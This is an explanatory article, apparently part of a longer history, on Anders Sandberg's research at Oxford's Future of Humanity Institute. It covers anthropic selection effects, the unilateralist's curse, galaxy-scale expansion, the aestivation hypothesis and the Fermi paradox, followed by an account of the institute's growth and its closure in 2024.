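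The LHC began operating in late 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. This seems to be evidence against a high risk, though it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from zero. Sandberg's next paper on the subject questioned whether survival is evidence at all.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, wrote *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) with Sandberg and Bostrom. They argue that an observation selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. This bias arises because only some histories leave anyone alive to observe them.

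Their example is a supervolcanic eruption with a probability P of 0.5 in a given million years, which humans have a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and on the other 500 there is one, which people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with people, and on just 50 of these, or 9 per cent, do geologists find an eruption in the record. In general the proportion is

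PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

which here is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the larger this factor becomes, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

They expected the bias to affect hazards that scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own record, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. It should matter less for exploding stars, which astronomers can also count in other galaxies.

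Observer selection effects matter a great deal to the debate over collider safety. In 1983 the astronomers Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays strike the Earth and Moon with more energy than any accelerator could produce, yet both have survived. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would find their planet intact however often such collisions destroyed planets. The RHIC analysis had not accounted for this. Tegmark and Bostrom addressed the problem using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^-12 per year.

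In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that no correction is needed. He points out that the 9 per cent figure is what survivors will find if the true rate is 50 per cent, whereas a geologist has to work out the true rate from the record. The fact that people have survived is itself evidence about that rate.

Suppose, for example, that people have lived through eleven periods with one eruption on record, and are deciding between a true rate of 1 in 2 and a true rate of 1 in 11. If they take their survival for granted, the record is about four times as likely under the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely under the lower rate. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1, so the observed frequency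 is a good guide to the true rate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, whose existence does not depend on the Earth's volcanoes. She can study the Earth's record of eruptions and treat them like tosses of a biased coin. Jack, on Earth, can know everything about the eruptions that Jill knows, and the only difference, that he is Jack, gives him no information about volcanoes.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could still dispute one point in the argument, which Thomas acknowledges is controversial. Some philosophers think people should reason as if they did not yet know which observer they were, and on some versions of that view the number of observers affects the probabilities. But ordinary reasoning about coins would then depend on how many people a toss might bring into existence. That is hard to accept, and Thomas seems to be right about the volcano example. Even some who accept the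 shadow think its effect is limited. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years.

### One optimist is enough

Many human-made disasters, unlike natural ones, depend on someone's judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom could act in a way that affects everybody. For instance, a scientist might publish details of a dangerous virus, or one country might start cooling the planet.

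Suppose the step would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each person estimates its value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. One person deciding alone would act 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person acts rises to 58 per cent with five people and 82 per cent with ten. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish, because the person who most overestimates the step's value decides whether it is taken. The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the winner's curse, which Armstrong (2016) describes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* as the problem that the winner of an auction has often paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

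As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. The group could talk until they agree, or vote and abide by the result. Each person could also demand stronger evidence before acting, since the most optimistic member is likely to move first. The table shows how several rules work out for the same five people when a project is harmful (worth −1) and when it is good (worth +1).

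| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act if their estimate is above 0 | 58% | over 99% |
| Anyone may act if their estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| A majority must have estimates above 0 | 3% | 97% |
| All five must have estimates above 0 | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does very well here, but only because the five people's errors are independent. If they had all read the same misleading article, voting would help much less. Requiring unanimity takes conformity too far and blocks more than half of the good projects.

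In practice that loss could be large, since whistle-blowers and dissenting scientists often act against the judgement of their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history does not clearly support their principle. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, because people who know how fallible they are will act more cautiously. The second row of the table supports this, though people must still know roughly how many others could act and how large their errors tend to be. The case for conformity is strongest when a step is irreversible and waiting does little harm, because a good project can usually go ahead later.

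### Six hours of sunlight

How much humanity would lose in one of these disasters depends partly on how far a civilization could spread. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used exploratory engineering to estimate this. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task they can perform. These assumptions allow for self-replicating machines, since an acorn is already a small device that builds a large structure and makes more acorns.

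"Eternity in Six Hours", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, describes a plan to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that captures much of the Sun's light. The plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines mine the planet and launch the material into orbit as solar collectors, whose power speeds up the mining. Because the growth is exponential, the machines would take the whole planet apart in 31 years.

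The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as magnetic coil guns, which fire probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator that builds more probes when it arrives. By the paper's figures, a gram of diamond could hold brain emulations of the entire population of Britain, so data storage is no obstacle. Stopping is harder because the probe has to carry its own fuel to slow down. A fission rocket needs about a million times the mass of the replicator.

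| Rocket used for stopping | Probe mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reachable | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The fusion launch takes the most energy, about 1.4×10^30 joules. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm converts a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of that, so powering the launch takes the six hours of the title. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in a conservative design from 1980, the same launch would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy.

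They thought the estimates of rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust were the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. They allowed for this by sending 40 probes to each galaxy, but the number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each. The assumption of full automation is a bigger uncertainty, because nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

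If humans could do this, older civilizations could have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. With faster probes launched five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million. This makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain, because any explanation has to account for the absence of visitors from millions of galaxies as well as our own. Even if most aliens prefer to stay at home, one expansionist group anywhere in that region could have sent the probes.

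### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that old alien civilizations may have already claimed large parts of the universe and be lying dormant until it cools down, when they will use it. This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer sleep of some animals.

The reason for waiting is Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. If the temperature halves, the same energy can erase twice as many bits. A computer can avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors.

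Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero because of radiation left over from the Big Bang. As the universe expands, this temperature will fall to about 3×10^-30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years and then stop falling. A unit of energy would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it is today. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass converted to energy in that era could power more computation than the observable universe could today.

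Sandberg and colleagues doubted that anyone could achieve the full gain. At the lowest temperatures, getting rid of the heat from a single erasure would take about 10^17 years. They thought 10^-8 degrees was a more realistic working temperature, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. The gain would then be a factor of about 300 million.

The hypothesis also works only if sleeping civilizations agree among themselves, defend their territory and stay almost invisible. Astronomers could test it, though. Sleeping civilizations would want to protect their supplies, so galaxies might lose less matter to intergalactic space than expected, or galaxy clusters might be more massive than standard cosmology allows.

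Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the thermodynamics. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had done some of the early work on reversible computing that the hypothesis relied on. Erasing a bit means moving its entropy, or disorder, elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that this entropy must go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature determined how much energy was needed to erase a bit.

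A civilization can put the disorder from erasing a computer's memory in many places other than the background radiation. For example, it can run an engine on the heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one. The engine can clear the memory by pushing the disorder into the colder object, until both objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two objects were from equilibrium at the start, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for the background radiation to cool.

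Bennett and colleagues built a model in which waiting is worthwhile, but it required a store of energy that could do a great deal of work while absorbing almost no entropy, which real matter does not provide. Waiting would make sense only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference in temperature. Their analysis leaves out some effects of cosmic expansion, so it may not settle what happens in the very distant future. For the present, though, a civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would have no reason to sleep and good reason to gather matter, and that activity should be easier for astronomers to see.

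## The Fermi paradox and the institute's last years, 2018 to 2024

If advanced civilizations have good reason to gather all the matter they can reach, it is odd that astronomers see no sign of any. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle in 1950, and in 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote the equation people have used to think about it since. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that the puzzle comes from misusing the equation.

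The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Range in the 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year in the galaxy | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Earth-like planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Fraction of those planets where life begins | almost 0 to 1 |
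| fi | Fraction of living planets that produce intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

People usually multiply single best guesses, or point estimates, for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a simpler example to show what goes wrong. Suppose nine independent factors decide whether a star produces a civilization, and the best guess for each is 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations. The chance of an empty galaxy would be only 3.7×10^-44.

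If each factor is instead known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, the average is still 100 civilizations. But several factors can now be low at once. When Sandberg and his co-authors drew the nine values at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time. The median expected number is only about nine, because a few very crowded galaxies pull up the average.

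They then did the same with the real equation, in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly picked one at random for each factor and multiplied them. This gave a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one civilization in the galaxy, even though people who write about aliens tend to be optimists.

The second version used the ranges in the table, which reflect their own view of what science leaves open. For every factor except fl, each power of ten within the range had an equal chance. The mean was 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. We were effectively alone in the galaxy in 52 per cent of cases, and in the observable universe in 38 per cent. An optimist who quotes the mean and a pessimist who quotes the median could therefore agree about every factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that people who know what we know should not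 be surprised if humans are alone, but they do not claim that we are.

### Learning from an empty sky

Failing to find aliens is evidence of their absence, but how strong it is depends on what one thinks they would do. Hearing nothing from about 1,000 stars raises the chance of an empty galaxy by only about one percentage point. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which still treats the puzzle as unresolved, similarly notes that 60 years of listening without hearing anything is much less puzzling than 6,000 would be.

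The large update comes from assuming that some civilizations would settle the whole galaxy, which even slow ships could do in a fraction of its age. Nobody appears to have done so. On that assumption, the chance of an empty galaxy rises from 53 to 99.6 per cent, and the chance of an empty observable universe from 39 to 85 per cent. (The starting figures are a point higher here than in the main result.)

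An empty sky could be bad news for humans, depending on the reason for it. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever makes it so hard for dead matter to become a civilization that spreads across the stars. We have already passed the filter if it is the origin of life, but we are still in danger if it is that technological species soon destroy themselves. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing, because a second origin of life nearby would suggest that the filter is still ahead of us.

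Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that the absence of any sign of alien civilizations lowers estimates of how often life and intelligence arise much more than it lowers estimates of how long civilizations last. The Drake equation multiplies these factors together, and evidence that the product is small mostly lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor. Their range for the lifetime of civilizations covers eight powers of ten, while their estimate of how often life arises could be off by a hundred powers of ten. If both uncertainties followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, each estimate would shift in proportion to its variance, and the estimate for life would shift by nearly 500 times as many powers of ten. If life or intelligence rarely arises, one argument for expecting human extinction soon no longer holds, though nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are just as dangerous.

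The result also assumes that the factors are independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had already shown why that matters in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015), which compares several starting assumptions about the chances of life, intelligence and long survival. In the most extreme case the three chances are always equal, so silence lowers the chance of survival exactly as much as the chance of life. Sandberg answers that Drake divided the problem into naturally independent parts. That seems to answer the extreme case, since it is hard to see why the chemistry of the first cells would determine how a species handles nuclear weapons.

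### How much rests on the origin of life

The figure for the whole observable universe depends heavily on fl. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord set

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

where λ is the rate at which life forms per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable material on a planet and t is the time available. The product λVt is the number of times life should start on a typical planet. They gave it a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. In half of the cases, life therefore starts on most suitable planets. In about a third, it starts on fewer than one in 10^20.

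They chose such a wide spread because the first self-copying molecule may have been very unlikely to form. Suppose it was a chain of four kinds of unit, which had to join in one exact order by chance. Each extra unit would make the right order four times less likely, so not knowing whether the chain needed 50 units or 150 would make the probability uncertain by 60 orders of magnitude.

Fodor replied in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020) that catalysts probably sped up early chemistry enormously, and that nothing in the original paper justifies the particular number chosen. He rebuilt the model and gave fl a range based on published estimates, as for the other factors. This lowered the chance of an empty observable universe from 26 per cent in his reconstruction to 0.004 per cent, but the chance of an empty galaxy barely changed, from 47 to 50 per cent.

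So only the claim about our galaxy passes this test. Sandberg also needs the claim about the universe to explain the lack of visitors, because if "Eternity in Six Hours" is right, they could come from other galaxies.

The paper's own checks only partly address Fodor's criticism. With every other factor set to its most favourable value, uncertainty about life alone still gave a 41 per cent chance of an empty galaxy and a 32 per cent chance of an empty observable universe, so the result doesn't depend on pessimism about the other factors. But this check keeps the standard deviation at 50. Repeating the calculation with 20 gives about 27 and 14 per cent, and with 10 it gives about 12 and 1 per cent.

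The version based on published estimates avoids the problem and puts the chance of an empty observable universe at about 8 per cent. But its very low estimates are unreliable. Fodor traced six to their sources and found that the paper had misreported four. Sandberg says that removing the most pessimistic estimates leaves the overall picture much the same.

Fodor also complains that multiplying fractions is biased towards tiny answers. This is not quite right, since spreading out the guesses in the nine-factor example left the average at 100. He argues more convincingly that discovering another way for life to begin should make life more likely, but can make the model's results less optimistic if the discovery is treated as a reason for a wider spread.

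Fodor prefers to put fl between 0.01 and 1, which gives a 6 per cent chance of an empty galaxy and practically no chance of an empty universe. He relies partly on a 2002 argument by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis that life began so soon after the Earth became habitable that it must begin fairly often on similar planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces their confidence to their starting assumption that every value of the probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. That assumption gives values below one in a million only a one-in-a-million chance before any evidence is considered. Spreading the initial guess across orders of magnitude gives much more weight to the possibility that life is rare.

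A deeper disagreement is over whether life on Earth is any evidence of how common life is. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it isn't, because observers will find themselves on a living planet whether life is common or rare. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) discusses a reply by Whitmire, who thinks that old evidence still counts. If he is right, the lowest values of fl lose almost all their weight, since a value of 10^-20 would make life on Earth a 10^-20 coincidence. Carter's defenders can answer that in a big enough universe life will arise somewhere even at those odds, and only there will anyone exist to observe it. Sandberg and Thomas have the same kind of dispute about observation selection effects over the anthropic shadow, and it could matter more to the final answer than any new measurement of planets.

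### Did intelligence need several lucky breaks?

Sandberg and Drexler returned to the question with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and the biologist Michael Bonsall in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021). They built on another idea of Carter's, that intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable.

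If all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, however unlikely each one was. For example, if a planet like Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence needs five hard steps, then on planets where all five happen in time, the first comes after about 0.9 billion years on average, whether it would normally take 100 billion years or 10^50 years. An early start for life is therefore much weaker evidence that life arises easily than Lineweaver and Davis supposed.

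Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors combined the dates of transitions such as the origin of life and of complex cells with very wide initial guesses about how long each should take. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg notes that the result assumes there were hard transitions. Hanson and others made the same assumption in their 2021 "grabby aliens" model, in which expanding civilizations are rare but have already settled about half the universe.

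Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright questioned that assumption in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They suggested that the timing of evolutionary transitions depended mostly on changes in the environment, such as oxygen building up enough to support large animals. Once conditions were right, the next transition may have been fairly likely. A transition that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out, or its first occurrence may have prevented later ones.

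The 2021 paper had said that a good explanation of the long delays that did not rely on rare chance events would undermine its conclusion. Mills and colleagues offer a plausible one, but they have not shown that the steps were easy, and few planets may ever build up enough oxygen. Their case would be stronger if astronomers found oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets, or if there were evidence that a supposedly unique transition had happened twice.

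### Growth and decline

FHI was near its largest when the Fermi paper came out. It grew from three salaried researchers under Bostrom to around 40 staff just before the pandemic, with teams working on biological risk and AI governance. Most of the new money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The foundation gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

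A large part of the money remained unspent. Sandberg blames this on the faculty's limited capacity to hire and its freeze on hiring and fundraising, which began in 2020. The AI governance team left in 2021 to become an independent organization, and by June 2022 FHI was back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

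Sandberg's Final Report came out with the announcement. Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* dates it to 12 April. Sandberg calls the report an epitaph and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

Sandberg thinks FHI did best when it worked on subjects before they became fashionable, stayed with them for years and hired people from many disciplines. He also counts the organizations and research fields that grew out of it as successes. He says its failures included putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford and keeping its informal structure for too long as it grew. In personal comments in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, he compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

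### Why Oxford closed it

The university has said very little about closing FHI. In one statement it called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers. In another, which Ough quotes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for research. Neither statement gives a reason, but Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI.

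Early press reports add little on this point. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, repeated Bostrom's complaint of a "pressure to conform" and Sandberg's of "suffocation" by bureaucracy. Ough's account is the most detailed and includes criticism of both sides. It is not entirely independent, though, because the magazine that published it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor.

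Former staff told Ough that the university's rules made ordinary work absurdly slow. For example, FHI had an offer of funding to expand its COVID-19 forecasts but never did so, because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his August 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, criticized Bostrom's management and said Bostrom had neglected relations with the university. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty, outlasted FHI, so the subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the closure.

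Sandberg leaves out both the letter and the controversy over an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. Bostrom, then 23, wrote that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in describing how others would take the remark. In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to publish the email, he released it himself with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter for him. According to a Guardian story reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, some academics found his answers evasive, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words.

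The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and the university has not contradicted him. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot have started the decline. A history of FHI's last years should still have included the email, because it may have made FHI harder to rescue: Bostrom could not contact his colleagues during the investigation.

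Sandberg has since joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm. He has also been writing *Grand Futures*, a very long book about what physics would allow an advanced civilization to achieve and how far humanity is from those limits. It is meant to include most of the results of his last research programme at FHI. The book was unpublished when FHI closed, and in 2025 Ough still described it as coming soon.
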